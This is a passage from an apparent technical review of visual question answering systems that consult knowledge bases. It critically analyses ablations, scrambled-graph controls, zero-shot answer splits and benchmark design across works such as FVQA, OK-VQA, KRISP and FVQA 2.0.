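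H′ = σ(D^(−1/2) (A + I) D^(−1/2) H W)

H is a table with one row for each node. A records which nodes are linked, and adding the identity matrix I links each node to itself, so that it keeps some of its own information. D contains the number of links for each node, and scaling by D keeps nodes with many links from dominating the others. W contains the weights that the network learns, and σ is a simple non-linear function. After two updates, a node's row includes information from nodes up to two links away. A final classifier gives each node a probability of being the answer, and the system outputs the most probable one.

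This system reached 69.35% accuracy, or 72.97% when the researchers supplied the correct relation. The result depended on the graph. When the system used only the most probable relation, accuracy was 50.36% with no graph layers (below the original FVQA system), 54.60% with one, 65.80% with two and 56.90% with three. The large advantage of two layers over one or three is a little suspicious. Narasimhan and colleagues attribute the drop at three to overfitting. They appear to have compared these settings on the test questions themselves, so the best score may be somewhat inflated.

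Retrieving more facts did not always help. Going from 100 facts to 500 raised the chance of including the correct one from 84.8% to 93.1%, but accuracy fell from 69.35% to 60.22%. In terms of the product in section 2, use worsened by more than retrieval improved. With 50 facts, accuracy was 58.93%, because the correct fact was missing more often.

Narasimhan and colleagues also divided the errors, the remaining 30.65% of questions, by step. They assigned 15.20 points to retrieval, 9.4 to predicting the relation and 6.05 to choosing the answer from the graph. The retrieval figure is the share of questions whose correct fact was not in the top 100, so it assumes that none of those questions was answered correctly by luck. Still, about half of the errors arose in retrieval, before the graph network received any input.

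### Questions written from the facts

All the FVQA scores depend on how Wang and colleagues collected the questions. Each of the 38 volunteers picked a photograph, then one of the objects, scenes or actions listed for it, and then a fact about that thing from the knowledge base. The website displayed the fact as a sentence, such as "Train is slower than plane". After choosing the fact, the volunteer wrote a question that needed both the photograph and the fact, and whose answer was one of the two concepts the fact linked.

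Every question therefore has its supporting fact in the knowledge base, so coverage, the first term in the product, is 1 by design. Linking is also easier than usual because each question concerns something from the researchers' own list of visual concepts. Someone who photographs an unfamiliar building doesn't know what DBpedia contains and may ask about something it lacks. FVQA cannot show how often that would happen or how the systems would respond. Volunteers who have just read a fact are also likely to reuse its words in their questions, which particularly favours the word-overlap score.

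The knowledge-base systems learned from annotated supporting facts, while the baselines learned only from images, questions and answers. The FVQA system learned its query types from these facts, and *Straight to the Facts* learned from the correct fact for every training question. This extra supervision may explain some of the difference in accuracy, and it would not be available for a new collection of questions unless people annotated the facts for those too.

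The random splits also don't test unfamiliar answers. Training and test sets use different photographs, but they can share facts and answers, and the 5,826 questions rely on only 4,216 distinct facts. The 500 most frequent answers cover 93.68% of the questions in the training halves, so limiting a system to a fixed list of answers puts few questions out of reach. Other researchers later re-split FVQA so that the test answers were absent from training, and built an adversarial version called FVQA 2.0, because it was unclear from the original scores whether lookup helps beyond the training data.

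## Controlled experiments that remove, scramble or prune the facts

The FVQA comparisons do not show how much of the lead came from the facts, because the systems with a knowledge base also had a list of named objects and extra supervision. Even when two systems get the same inputs and training data, the one with a knowledge base usually has extra network layers. These layers add parameters and computation steps, and training them can change what the rest of the network learns. Any of these differences might raise accuracy even if every fact were wrong.

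An ablation changes one part of a system and keeps the rest as it was. Taking out the whole knowledge component measures the facts and the added layers together. To separate the two, researchers can keep the layers and scramble the facts, for instance by redrawing the links in a graph at random, so that "dog" might connect to "voltage" instead of "animal". This gives three accuracies, and the total gain splits into two parts:

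A(real) − A(none) = [A(scrambled) − A(none)] + [A(real) − A(scrambled)]

The first bracket estimates how much the added layers contribute, and the second estimates how much the facts contribute. The split is approximate because scrambled facts can mislead a network in ways that missing facts would not, which would make the first bracket too small and the second too large.

In pruning experiments, researchers delete only the facts about one subject, then check whether accuracy falls on questions about that subject and stays the same on others.

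### Encyclopedia text as an extra input

*Ask Me Anything* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2015) ran an early removal test. Its system predicts which of 256 attributes, such as "umbrella", "beach" and "sunny", apply to a photograph, then retrieves a short description of each of the five most probable ones from DBpedia. A program called Doc2Vec turns the combined descriptions into a list of 500 numbers. A recurrent network takes in this list, the attribute probabilities and a summary of five machine-written captions, then reads the question and writes an answer. When asked why the people on a beach have umbrellas, the system answered "shade", a use that DBpedia's description of umbrellas mentions.

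The table gives accuracy in per cent on the VQA validation data. Both versions use attributes and captions.

| Question type | Without DBpedia text | With DBpedia text |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 55.04 | 55.96 |
| Why | 9.63 | 13.53 |
| What animal | 70.65 | 71.70 |
| What brand | 33.78 | 34.60 |
| How many | 46.61 | 47.38 |
| What colour | 48.65 | 48.86 |
| Where | 25.92 | 26.00 |
| Which | 39.55 | 38.70 |

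A small overall gain is unsurprising, since few questions in this dataset need outside facts. "Why" questions gained the most, which fits the idea that they depend on general knowledge, but the system still got most of them wrong.

Other results are harder to explain by facts. On COCO-QA, a dataset that a program generated from image captions, adding the DBpedia text raised accuracy on counting questions from 69.98% to 75.33%, the largest gain of any question type in the table. Yet an encyclopedia's description of giraffes doesn't include the number of giraffes in a particular photograph. Wu and colleagues suggested that some counting questions use words that don't match the labels in the captions. If so, the descriptions might help by supplying related words.

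The caption results support the same conclusion. The DBpedia text added 2.19 points on the VQA data when the network had no captions, but only 0.92 when it did. Captions describe the image and contain no encyclopedic facts, so it seems that a better description of the image could also have provided over half of the text's benefit. *Ask Me Anything* reports no test in which the descriptions were shuffled once among the attributes, so that each attribute kept the description of an unrelated one throughout. This would have been a useful control because the network would still have received a distinct text for each attribute, but with the wrong facts.

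The system also retrieved the same five descriptions whatever the question was. The experiment therefore says little about what better-targeted facts could do.

### OK-VQA, a dataset without supporting facts

Most later ablations use the dataset from *OK-VQA* ("outside knowledge VQA"; Marino, Rastegari and colleagues, 2019), which was built so that the image alone would not be enough to answer the questions. One question asks which American president people associate with the stuffed animal in the picture. The system has to recognise a teddy bear and know its link to Theodore Roosevelt.

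Crowd workers wrote questions about everyday photographs from the Microsoft COCO collection, trying to fool a "smart robot". Five other workers answered each question. The researchers filtered 86,700 questions by hand and kept 34,921 that seemed to need outside knowledge. They then removed questions on which the workers never agreed and thinned out those with very common answers, because "winter" was too often correct for "What season is it?" This left 14,055 questions, 9,009 for training and 5,046 for testing.

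Unlike FVQA's volunteers, the question writers did not start from a stored fact, so a knowledge base may lack the fact needed to answer a question, and nobody has annotated which fact a system should find. Scoring follows the VQA rule, with each of the five answers counted twice. An answer that one worker gave therefore earns 0.6, and an answer that two gave earns full marks.

The network MUTAN scored 26.41% with no lookup and 27.84% with sentences retrieved from Wikipedia. Adding retrieved sentences to a second network, BAN, raised its score from 25.17% to 25.61%. A network given only the question scored 14.93%.

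OK-VQA tests unfamiliar facts better than it tests unfamiliar objects or answers. Its photographs come from a collection that researchers routinely use to train vision systems. The 2,000 most frequent answers cover 88.5% of the test set, so a model that chooses from a fixed list of answers can do well.

### KRISP and the randomly rewired graph

*KRISP* (Marino, Chen and colleagues, 2020) ran the scrambled-facts control on OK-VQA. Its model combines a transformer with a graph network that works on stored facts. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, processes a sequence by letting every item draw on all the others. The one in KRISP takes in the question and the image features, and starts from the weights of BERT, a language model trained on books and Wikipedia.

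The facts come from DBpedia, ConceptNet, Visual Genome's annotated scenes and hasPart KB, a collection of facts about the parts of things. DBpedia alone supplied over 24 million links, far too many for the network to process. The researchers kept only links between concepts that occur in the training questions or answers, or among the roughly 4,000 labels their image classifiers can produce. According to the main text, this left about 36,000 links among 8,000 concepts. An appendix gives 361,999 links, probably with an extra digit by mistake.

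For each question, every concept in the graph starts with 433 numbers:

- one showing whether the question mentions the concept;
- four giving the confidence of four image classifiers that it is in the picture;
- 300 from its GloVe word vector;
- 128 summarising the transformer's output.

Two graph layers then pass information along the links. The graph network in *Out of the Box* used the same weights for every link, but KRISP learns separate weights for each type of relation and each direction, so "dog is an animal" and "animal is a dog" have different effects. If someone asks what the female of the pictured animal is called and the classifiers detect a sheep, information can pass from "sheep" to "ewe".

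KRISP then scores every concept that is also a possible answer:

yᵢ = σ((Wₛgᵢ + bₛ) · (W_z z + b_z))

Here gᵢ is the list of numbers for concept i after the graph layers, and z is the transformer's summary of the image and question. The W and b terms are learned weights that convert gᵢ and z to lists of the same length. The dot multiplies these lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and σ converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. The transformer half scores the answers separately, and KRISP outputs the answer with the highest score from either half.

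For the control, Marino and colleagues connected the concepts at random but kept the concepts, inputs and network the same. They also trained versions with only one source of facts. Each figure below is the average of three training runs, with the standard deviation.

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer alone | 29.26 | 0.76 |
| KRISP, random links | 30.15 | 0.17 |
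| KRISP, Visual Genome only | 30.62 | 0.20 |
| KRISP, hasPart KB only | 30.68 | 0.59 |
| KRISP, DBpedia only | 31.69 | 1.19 |
| KRISP, ConceptNet only | 31.82 | 0.37 |
| KRISP, all four sources | 32.31 | 0.24 |

Of the total gain of 3.05 points, the network with random links accounts for 0.89 (29%) and the real links for the other 2.16 (71%). The 0.89-point gain may be noise, given how much the transformer's accuracy varied between runs. The 2.16-point gain is many times larger than the variation in the two versions being compared, and it corresponds to about 109 more correct answers on the test set. This is the best evidence in this group of studies that the content of a knowledge base matters in VQA.

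The comparison with random links may still overstate the contribution of the facts, because random links mix the numbers that represent unrelated concepts, which could hurt performance. A version with no links between concepts would have been a useful second control. ConceptNet alone gave most of the benefit of all four sources, while Visual Genome and hasPart KB did little better than random links.

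The type and direction of the links seem to matter too. A simpler graph network that ignores both reached 30.58% accuracy, close to the result with random links. The simpler network also has fewer weights, so this comparison is less controlled than the one with random links.

#### Where the gain ends up

A further test suggests that only part of KRISP's gain comes from looking things up. Marino and colleagues scored the two halves of the trained model separately. The transformer half, which receives nothing from the graph network when it answers, reached 31.47%, compared with 29.26% for the same transformer trained alone. About 2.2 of the 3.05 points gained therefore remain if one discards the graph after training.

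KRISP's graph and transformer halves learn together, so when the graph half makes a mistake in training, the correction also adjusts the transformer. With this connection blocked, the transformer half scored only 28.19%. Much of KRISP's improvement therefore comes from knowledge in the weights, or at least better use of it. If an editor corrected a triple in the graph after training, the transformer half would still give the same answers, but the graph half, which supplied 47% of KRISP's final answers, could respond to the correction.

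The gain also depended on how much the transformer had learned beforehand. Without BERT's language training, the graph added 4.46 points. After additional training on the large VQA dataset, the full model outscored the transformer by 1.80 points (38.90% against 37.10%). When only the transformer half received this training, the difference was 0.69 points.

#### Rare answers

Marino and colleagues also argued that the graph helps with rare answers. On the test set, KRISP gave 1,349 different answers, 780 of them correct, while the transformer gave 1,247, 719 of them correct. That 8.5% increase in different correct answers could reflect the rise of about 10% in accuracy, since a model that gets more questions right will usually get more different answers right as well. Somewhat better evidence is that KRISP's correct answers were a little less common, with an average frequency rank of 456.7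 compared with 427.4 for the transformer. There is no figure for the version with random links, so it is unclear whether the facts caused this difference.

All of these answers appeared in KRISP's training data, because the model chooses from a closed list of 2,250 answers that each occur at least ten times in the training annotations. Its graph also covers only concepts from the training data and the classifiers' labels. The experiment therefore shows that facts can help connect familiar concepts, but it doesn't test whether KRISP could handle unfamiliar ones.

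### Using the facts only in training

In *Reasoning over Vision and Language*, Shevchenko, Teney and colleagues (2021) used a knowledge base to train their system but not to answer questions. They started from LXMERT, a transformer for images and text, and tried to make its word vectors reflect how the knowledge base relates the same words.

They first obtained a vector for every entry in the knowledge base, such that related entries tend to have similar vectors. A program then searched the training text for phrases that match an entry, such as "vitamin" or "tennis court". For each match k, it adds up the transformer's vectors for the words in the phrase to get cₖ. A learned linear layer converts this sum to the length of the knowledge-base vector vₖ, and the training penalises the distance between the two:

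c′ₖ = W cₖ + b

L = L_main + λ Σₖ ‖c′ₖ − vₖ‖²

L_main is the ordinary training loss, which measures errors on the task. The second term is the alignment loss, weighted by λ. Because of the linear layer, the transformer only has to arrange its own vectors so that a simple transformation recovers the knowledge-base vectors, rather than copy them.

With ConceptNet, accuracy rose from 37.26% to 39.04% on OK-VQA and from 52.30% to 54.27% on FVQA. The standard deviations over three runs were below 0.3, so these gains are probably real, though modest beside the effect of other training choices. The version of LXMERT that its creators supplied scored 42.94% on OK-VQA, but Shevchenko and colleagues could not reproduce this with the published code, which uses a simpler training procedure. The unexplained gap between the two versions is about three times the gain from ConceptNet on OK-VQA.

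The alignment loss helped only when it was used during pretraining, the long first stage on captions and general visual questions. Adding it just in the final training on OK-VQA gave a score of 36.99%, slightly below the baseline.

#### Facts or better word meanings?

The method also helped on two tasks that do not require outside facts. On SNLI-VE, where a model predicts whether a picture supports a sentence, accuracy rose from 74.05% to 75.24%. On NLVR2, where a model predicts whether a sentence is true of a pair of pictures, accuracy rose from 71.31% to 72.59%. These gains are about two thirds the size of those on OK-VQA and FVQA.

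Shevchenko and colleagues attribute the improvements on tasks other than OK-VQA to better representations of words. In the baseline, the words with vectors closest to "vitamin" included "margarita" and "amphibious". With ConceptNet, they included "calcium" and "supplements". A model that has learned little about a word from image captions could benefit from a better representation of it on almost any task, and some of the improvement on OK-VQA may have the same cause.

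The ConceptNet vectors, called Numberbatch, combine the knowledge base's relations with word vectors learned from large amounts of ordinary text, so part of the benefit may come from that text rather than the triples. Aligning the model with plain word vectors would have tested this, but the published ablations don't include that test.

The same problem affects the comparison with Wikidata. In a smaller pretraining run, the baseline scored 36.71% on OK-VQA, the best Wikidata version 37.43% and the best ConceptNet version 38.12%. Wikidata gave no clear gain on the two visual reasoning tasks. The Wikidata set covered about 4.7 million entities and the ConceptNet set about 500,000, so ConceptNet's advantage did not come from size. Shevchenko and colleagues blame noise and ambiguous names in Wikidata, and note that its vectors came from the graph alone. OK-VQA also has many questions about everyday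 objects, which suits ConceptNet. Wikidata holds facts about particular places and famous people, but the system remained poor at questions about them, since a better word vector for "Paris" doesn't help much if the question never names the city in the picture.

#### Removing the facts about nutrition

Shevchenko and colleagues also ran a pruning test. They used keywords to find 19 test questions about nutrition. The baseline scored 71.11% on these and the model with ConceptNet scored 91.11%. They then deleted entries related to nutrition, such as "fiber", "protein" and "vitamin", and retrained the model. Its accuracy on the 19 questions fell to 68.89%, while its overall accuracy held steady.

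This design is good because extra computation or generally better training would not produce a loss confined to one subject. But with 19 questions, a fall of 22 points is about four answers. If exactly four answers changed, and each was equally likely to get better or worse, all four would change in the same direction one time in eight.

The choice of nutrition as the subject is also a concern, because the model's lead there was 20 points, against less than 2 on OK-VQA as a whole. A lead that large on so few questions is probably partly luck, and retraining would tend to reduce it even if the researchers had deleted nothing. They could have checked this by deleting an unrelated subject, such as musical instruments, and scoring the nutrition questions again. For a convincing test, they would need to choose dozens of subjects in advance and prune each in turn. The researchers suggest automating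 such tests.

### Other removal tests on OK-VQA

*ConceptBert* (Gardères, Ziaeefard and colleagues, 2020) added ConceptNet vectors to a transformer by letting each word of the question draw on the vectors of related concepts. Accuracy on OK-VQA rose from 31.35% to 33.66%, but feeding the same kind of vectors into the network in two simpler ways gave 31.37% and 31.95%. Most of the gain therefore depended on how the system combined its inputs, and the paper does not report results for the better method without ConceptNet. Accuracy on the ordinary VQA 2.0 dataset rose by a similar amount, from 67.9% to 69.95%, with gains on yes/no and counting questions too. As in the work of Shevchenko and colleagues, this suggests a general improvement alongside any benefit from facts.

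Ziaeefard and Lécué (2020), in *Towards Knowledge-Augmented Visual Question Answering*, retrieved ConceptNet facts for each question and arranged them in a small graph. Their system's accuracy was 25.95% without the graph, 26.08% with 10 facts, 29.03% with 30 and 27.92% with 50. The 10-fact version works almost as a control because it contains the added layers but gained only 0.13 points, which makes extra computation a less likely explanation for the full gain with 30 facts. They chose the best number of facts on the same data that they report, so 29.03% may be slightly too high.

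*Multi-Modal Answer Validation for Knowledge-Based VQA* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced MAVEx, which uses facts to check answers. A transformer called ViLBERT first proposes five candidates from the training answers. MAVEx then searches Wikipedia, ConceptNet and Google Images for evidence about each candidate and scores how well the evidence supports it. For a question about an English city famous for a tennis tournament, searching with the candidate "Wimbledon" finds a relevant sentence that a search with the question alone misses.

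ViLBERT alone scored 35.20%. Adding Wikipedia gave 38.63%, ConceptNet 38.56% and Google Images 38.30%, and all three together gave 40.28%. The sources are very different, yet each added between 3.1 and 3.4 points, which is a little suspicious. They may contain many of the same facts, but each version also adds similar layers and a similar checking step, which could account for part of the gain. Running the model with evidence retrieved for other, randomly chosen questions would help to decide between these explanations. MAVEx can only choose among five candidate answers, and always choosing the best one would have scored 59.7% on average.

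Wu and colleagues also noticed that common pretraining collections include images from the OK-VQA test set. The model of Shevchenko and colleagues and its baseline were both pretrained on some of these images, which probably inflates both scores without explaining the difference between them. For MAVEx, Wu and colleagues removed the test images and retrained ViLBERT.

*Boosting Knowledge-based Visual Question Answering with Structured Context Reasoning* (2026) reports the same kind of removal test on a newer system. Adding retrieved passages to notes about the image raised accuracy on OK-VQA from 47.5% to 49.0%, a smaller gain than in MAVEx, from a much higher starting point.

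### Scrambled graphs in text-only question answering

Researchers have tested corrupted knowledge more thoroughly in text-only question answering. In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) used two models that answer multiple-choice commonsense questions by combining BERT with a graph network over ConceptNet. They trained the models on the real graph, froze the weights, and then corrupted every link.

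Raman and colleagues corrupted the knowledge graph in several ways. For a link such as (Child, AtLocation, Classroom), they might swap its relation with that of another link, substitute the least plausible relation, or attach "child" to an unconnected concept instead of "classroom". In the most drastic version, they deleted all but 10 links in the graph. They also trained a program to find replacements that made the graph as implausible as possible while keeping the models' accuracy high. They found that extensive corruption had little or no effect on accuracy, including with some of the simple methods.

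If a frozen model answers equally well with a nonsensical graph, it was not relying on the graph's facts when it answered. Real facts could still have helped during training, as they seem to have helped KRISP's transformer half. Such models explain their decisions by highlighting the links that had the greatest weight, but these links are poor evidence of how a model reached its answer if false links would have worked equally well.

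*SalKG* (2021) offers one reason why models can be insensitive to changes in the facts. One version of its text-only system can ignore the graph for any question where the text seems sufficient. When the researchers shuffled the relation labels throughout the graph, this version's performance fell by less than 1% in two of the settings tested. Performance fell more in a version that depended more on individual parts of the graph.

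These tests don't show whether knowledge helps during training. *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks* (2023) addresses this question with experiments on text-only language models, in which random knowledge replaced the matched knowledge in both training and testing, as in KRISP's control. Across 12 datasets, the matched knowledge was no better than the random knowledge. The models' earlier gains must therefore have come mostly from how the researchers added knowledge, regardless of its content.

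This conflicts with the 2.16 points that KRISP gained from real links. Differences between the tasks may explain the conflict. A language model trained on large amounts of text already holds many of the facts in a text benchmark, while KRISP's transformer had little training on images and had to connect detected objects with words. The graph also links KRISP's inputs directly to its possible answers, so real links can guide it towards the right ones. But the KRISP result comes from one system on one dataset, and the text results are a reason not to assume that the other VQA gains would remain under the same control.

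Systems that put retrieved facts into a language model's input may depend on them more. *KGRAG-Ex* (2025) describes a text-only system of this kind for medical and general exam questions. The researchers removed single entries, single links or short chains from the retrieved part of a graph, and recorded which removal changed the output most often. Removing chains had the greatest effect in 57 of 128 examples from one medical dataset and in 23 of 37 from another benchmark. A changed output may not be worse, so these counts don't measure how much accuracy the facts added.

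The obvious missing experiment for VQA is to train KRISP on its real graph, freeze the model, and then rewire the graph's links. The transformer half would still score 31.47%, because it doesn't use the graph when answering. Any change in overall accuracy would come from the graph half, and would show how much that half's answers depend on facts that someone could later correct or extend.

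## Tests on answers and answer patterns absent from training

Most of the systems in those ablations could only give answers that appeared in their training data. Researchers have therefore rearranged existing datasets to test whether a knowledge base helps when the right answer is new. The test questions in these versions involve words, objects or answers that are absent from the training questions.

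### Withholding words and objects

Teney and van den Hengel (2016), in *Zero-Shot Visual Question Answering*, rearranged Visual7W, a multiple-choice dataset with four options per question. They randomly selected words that occur fewer than 20 times in the dataset and built the test set from questions that use at least one of them. All 10,559 new test questions contain a word absent from training, compared with 9% of the original test questions. The training photographs may still show the things these words name.

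Their network scored 64.7% on the original split and 54.1% on the new one, where guessing would score 25%. However, a new word appears in a wrong option in 87% of the test questions and in the correct answer in only 22%, so a network that avoids new words will often be right. When the correct answer did contain a new word, accuracy was 40.3%. One change to how the network compared answers with the image and question raised overall accuracy to 55.3% but lowered accuracy on these questions to 32.5%. The overall score therefore does not reliably measure how well a system handles new answers.

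Teney and van den Hengel also had the system retrieve up to four photographs from Google Images for each word in the question and the options, and add a summary of them to its input. This raised accuracy slightly on the new split, to 54.8%, but lowered it to 63.8% on the original split and from 40.3% to 38.1% on questions whose correct answer contained a new word. Pretrained GloVe word vectors helped much more. The network scored 47.3% on the new split with vectors learned only from the VQA training questions, almost seven points less than with GloVe.

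Ramakrishnan, Pal and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Visual Question Answering for Novel Objects*, withheld objects from training on the much larger VQA dataset. They reserved a fifth of the nouns and moved every question that mentioned one, in its wording or its answers, into the test set. One standard network's accuracy fell from 54.23% on the original split to 39.38% on the new one, and another's fell from 48.75% to 34.97%. The two splits have different test questions, so new objects may not explain the whole drop. The better network scored 47.56% on questions that mentioned only new objects, well above its average for the new split, probably because these included more yes/no questions.

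The researchers then added the new nouns to the vocabulary of the network's question encoder and pretrained the encoder on 74 million sentences from books. The better network improved by about one point, to 40.44%. The books only changed the network's weights, so neither of these early studies tested whether looking up facts helps.

### Withholding half of the answers

In *Zero-shot Visual Question Answering using Knowledge Graph*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran the most direct test of a knowledge base on new answers. They randomly divided the 500 most frequent answers in FVQA into 250 for training and 250 for testing, then assigned each question to the same side as its answer, which gave about 2,700 questions per side. They repeated the division five times and averaged the results. In the new split, called ZS-F-VQA, no test question has an answer that occurs in training, compared with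 about 94% of test questions in the ordinary FVQA split.

The base model scores each candidate answer by comparing two lists of numbers. One network produces a list from the image and question, and another produces a list of the same length from the answer's GloVe vector. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results, and chooses the answer with the highest total. New answers also have GloVe vectors, so the model can score them rather than choosing only from a list of training answers.

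Chen and colleagues trained three pairs of networks of this kind and call each result a space. The first space matches the image and question with answers, the second with relations, and the third with supporting entities. A supporting fact links the answer to another entry, the supporting entity, through a relation. For the question "Which object in this image is related to fly?", the relation is RelatedTo, the supporting entity is "fly" and the answer is "dragonfly".

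The system selects the most probable relations, R, and the most probable supporting entities, E. It then collects every entry that the graph connects to one of these entities by one of these relations:

C = {t : (t, r, e) or (e, r, t) is in the graph, for some r in R and e in E}

Each candidate answer a then receives a score, with a bonus s if it is in C:

score(a) = F(i, q) · G(a) / τ + s, if a is in C

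score(a) = F(i, q) · G(a) / τ, otherwise

F(i, q) is the list for the image and question, G(a) is the list for the answer, and τ is a scaling constant. Chen and colleagues call the bonus a mask. Without it, scores range from about 145 to 232, so two answers differ by at most about 87. A hard mask, with a bonus of 100, places every connected answer above every unconnected one. With a soft mask, such as a bonus of 10, an unconnected answer can still rank first if its original score is high enough. For the question about flying, the base model answered "airplane" and the masked model answered "dragonfly".

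The table shows how often the top-scoring answer was correct, in per cent.

| Test | Base model | With mask | Settings for the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answers, all 500 candidates | 0.11 | 29.39 | hard, 1 entity, 25 relations |
| New answers, only the 250 new candidates | 20.42 | 50.51 | hard, 3 entities, 15 relations |
| Ordinary FVQA split | 49.27 | 58.27 | soft, 1 entity, 3 relations |

#### How much of the gain comes from the facts

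The rise from 0.11% to 29.39% overstates the value of the graph. With all 500 candidates available, the base model almost always chose an answer from training, and it got about three questions right out of 2,760. Removing the training answers from the list raised its accuracy to 20.42% without any facts. A program could get the same 20.42% with the full list by subtracting a large constant from the score of every training answer, since these are never correct in this test. The mask gained about 9 points over that baseline.

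The mask also lost most of its effect when it used more entities. With 25 relations, increasing the number of entities from one to 25 reduced accuracy from 29.39% to 1.19%. This is probably because more entities bring more training answers into C, where they get the same bonus as the new answers, so the base model's bias determines which answer ranks highest.

The mask's 30-point gain with only the new candidates is better evidence, because the model has no training answers to favour. This gain also depends on having the graph at the time of answering, since the three pairs of networks share no learned weights and the mask can change an answer only through the graph's links. Without the graph, this system would return to the base model's scores, whereas KRISP kept most of its gain after its graph was discarded.

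Chen and colleagues did not test a scrambled graph. I expect one would reduce accuracy below 20.42%, because a hard mask would then promote answers more or less at random. If so, the real links account for nearly all of the 30 points.

However, the conditions were very favourable to lookup. Every FVQA question has its supporting fact in the graph. If the fact had been missing, the hard mask would have ranked the correct answer below every connected answer. The correct answer was always among the 250 or 500 candidates, while the graph has about 101,000 entries. The masked system also learned to predict relations and entities from annotated supporting facts, which the base model did not use.

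The best settings also depended on the measure. The settings that gave 50.51% with only the new candidates gave 12.22% with all 500. When the correct answer only had to be among the top ten of all 500 candidates, using five entities and 15 relations was best, at 75.34%. The settings with the best top-1 result reached 62.17% on this measure. Chen and colleagues appear to have compared these settings on the test questions, so the best figures may be slightly high. A real user would not know whether a question's answer had occurred in training, and so could not choose the settings on that basis.

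On the ordinary split, where most answers are familiar, the soft mask added 9 points and worked better than a hard one. The graph helped about three times as much with new answers as with mostly familiar ones. This fits the argument for lookup, although the base model also had more room to improve on the new answers. In a separate comparison on the ordinary split, putting facts into the answer vectors did not help. Vectors derived from the graph scored 44.13%, compared with 46.32% for GloVe vectors.

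### Changing how often answers are correct

The VQA-CP dataset keeps the answers familiar but changes how often each is correct between training and testing. Its questions come from the VQA v2 dataset and are sorted into 65 types by their first few words. Questions that share both a type and an answer are grouped together, and each group is assigned to either training or testing.

Teney and van den Hengel used VQA-CP to test their 2019 system, which adjusts its weights before it answers. The system first retrieves training questions that share words with the new question, have similar images, and contain one of the base model's five most probable answers. It then takes three small steps that reduce the network's error on these examples:

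θ′ = θ − α Σⱼ ∇L(sⱼ, f_θ(xⱼ))

Here θ is the current weights, xⱼ is a retrieved question with its image, sⱼ is the correct answer, and f_θ(xⱼ) is the network's prediction. L measures the error, ∇L is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and α sets the step size. During training, the system learns starting weights that give good answers after these adjustments. In the experiments, it adapted to the examples for 128 questions at a time, so the adjustment was less specific to each question than in the general idea.

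Accuracy on VQA-CP rose from 40.71% to 46.00%, a record at the time. The table shows accuracy in per cent for each type of question, and includes random guessing for the two types where Teney and van den Hengel measured it.

| Question type | Without adaptation | With adaptation | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 52.22 | 58.24 | 72.9 |
| Number | 11.85 | 29.49 | 34.1 |
| Other | 42.88 | 44.33 | not given |

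Guessing did better than the adapted system on both number and yes/no questions, and Teney and van den Hengel called these questions unreliable for analysis. The guesses for number questions were always "one" or "two". The yes/no guesses presumably favoured one answer, since a coin toss should score about 50%. The gain on other questions was only 1.45 points.

*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020), a critique that Teney and van den Hengel helped write, explains why guessing works so well. For each type of question in VQA-CP, the answer frequencies are roughly inverted between training and testing, so if most training answers are "yes", most test answers are "no". A program can count the training answers for each type and guess the rare ones most often, without using the image. The critique reports that very simple methods, including random guessing, beat the best published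 results on some types of question. Many published methods rely on this inversion, whether or not their designers intended it. VQA-CP also has no official validation set, so most researchers tuned their systems on the test questions. Teney and van den Hengel had avoided that in 2019 by holding out 8,000 training questions.

#### Controls with other material

Teney and van den Hengel ran several controls on the "other" questions, using a simpler network that scored 31.09% without adaptation. It scored 31.33% when adapted with randomly chosen question-answer pairs and 34.25% with relevant ones, so most of the gain depended on choosing relevant pairs.

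With image captions, by contrast, relevance made almost no difference. Randomly chosen captions raised accuracy to 34.00%, and the best method of choosing them raised it to 34.26%. The gain must therefore have come mostly from the extra captions or from training with them.

In another test, the system retrieved examples from the test set itself, leaving out all questions about the same image. Accuracy rose from 34.25% to 43.52%. A version whose training and retrieved data were cut to match the baseline's total did similarly well, so the amount of data doesn't explain the gain. This result is the most relevant to knowledge bases because the system used a collection it had not seen in training, without being retrained.

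But a question-answer pair helps in a different way from a triple. If someone asks what season a photograph shows, retrieved pairs give the names of seasons in the expected form and indicate which answers are common in the new data. A triple such as (Snow, RelatedTo, Winter) could help interpret the picture, but it doesn't indicate how common each answer is. The adapted network still chose from a fixed list of about 2,000 answers, so this experiment doesn't show that it could produce an answer outside that list.

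### New versions of familiar questions

*FVQA 2.0* (Lin, Wang and Byrne, 2023) tested whether systems trained on FVQA could answer variants of its test questions. The paper noted that 70% of the possible answers occur fewer than three times in FVQA, and that systems often answered "person", the most frequent answer, when the supporting fact was absent from training.

The researchers made the variants by turning questions into templates. For example, "What is used for storing liquid in this image?" relies on the fact that bottles are used to store liquid. Replacing "storing liquid" with a blank gives a template, and filling the blank from another ConceptNet fact about bottles gives the variant "What is used for holding water in this image?", which has the same answer. The other kind of variant keeps the wording but uses a different image, so that another answer is correct. A program used the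 object labels in Visual Genome to find suitable images. People then checked all 3,805 generated questions and kept 2,820.

The next table compares percentage accuracy on the variants with that on the original questions. RAVQA turns the image into text and uses T5, a pretrained language model, to write an answer. One version also retrieves triples written as text, such as "car has 4 wheels". TRiG is a similar system with retrieval, and ZS-F-VQA is the masked system of Chen and colleagues. The last column gives results after training with variants of the training questions.

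| System | Source questions | Variants | Variants, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZS-F-VQA | 63.67 | 49.97 | 74.06 |
| TRiG | 81.67 | 68.86 | 79.79 |
| RAVQA without retrieval | 84.59 | 71.48 | 82.38 |
| RAVQA with retrieval | 87.52 | 76.91 | 85.05 |

All four systems scored 10 to 14 points lower on the variants than on the source questions. But the source questions were unusually easy, and every system still did better on the variants than on the full FVQA test set. RAVQA without retrieval, for example, scored 66.19% on the full set.

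The two versions of RAVQA allow a fairly direct test of retrieval. Retrieval added 2.93 points on the source questions and 5.43 on the variants, so it helped more when the questions departed from the training pattern. It reduced the drop from source questions to variants from about 13 points to 11. The results varied by about two points between splits, so the size of this benefit is uncertain.

In this experiment, using the knowledge base's facts to write extra training questions helped more than retrieving them when answering. The extra training raised the version without retrieval to 82.38% on the variants, compared with 76.91% for the version with retrieval but no extra training. A program wrote the extra questions by inserting the facts into templates. This approach requires retraining whenever the facts change, however, and the same program wrote the test variants, which may have made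 the test easier.

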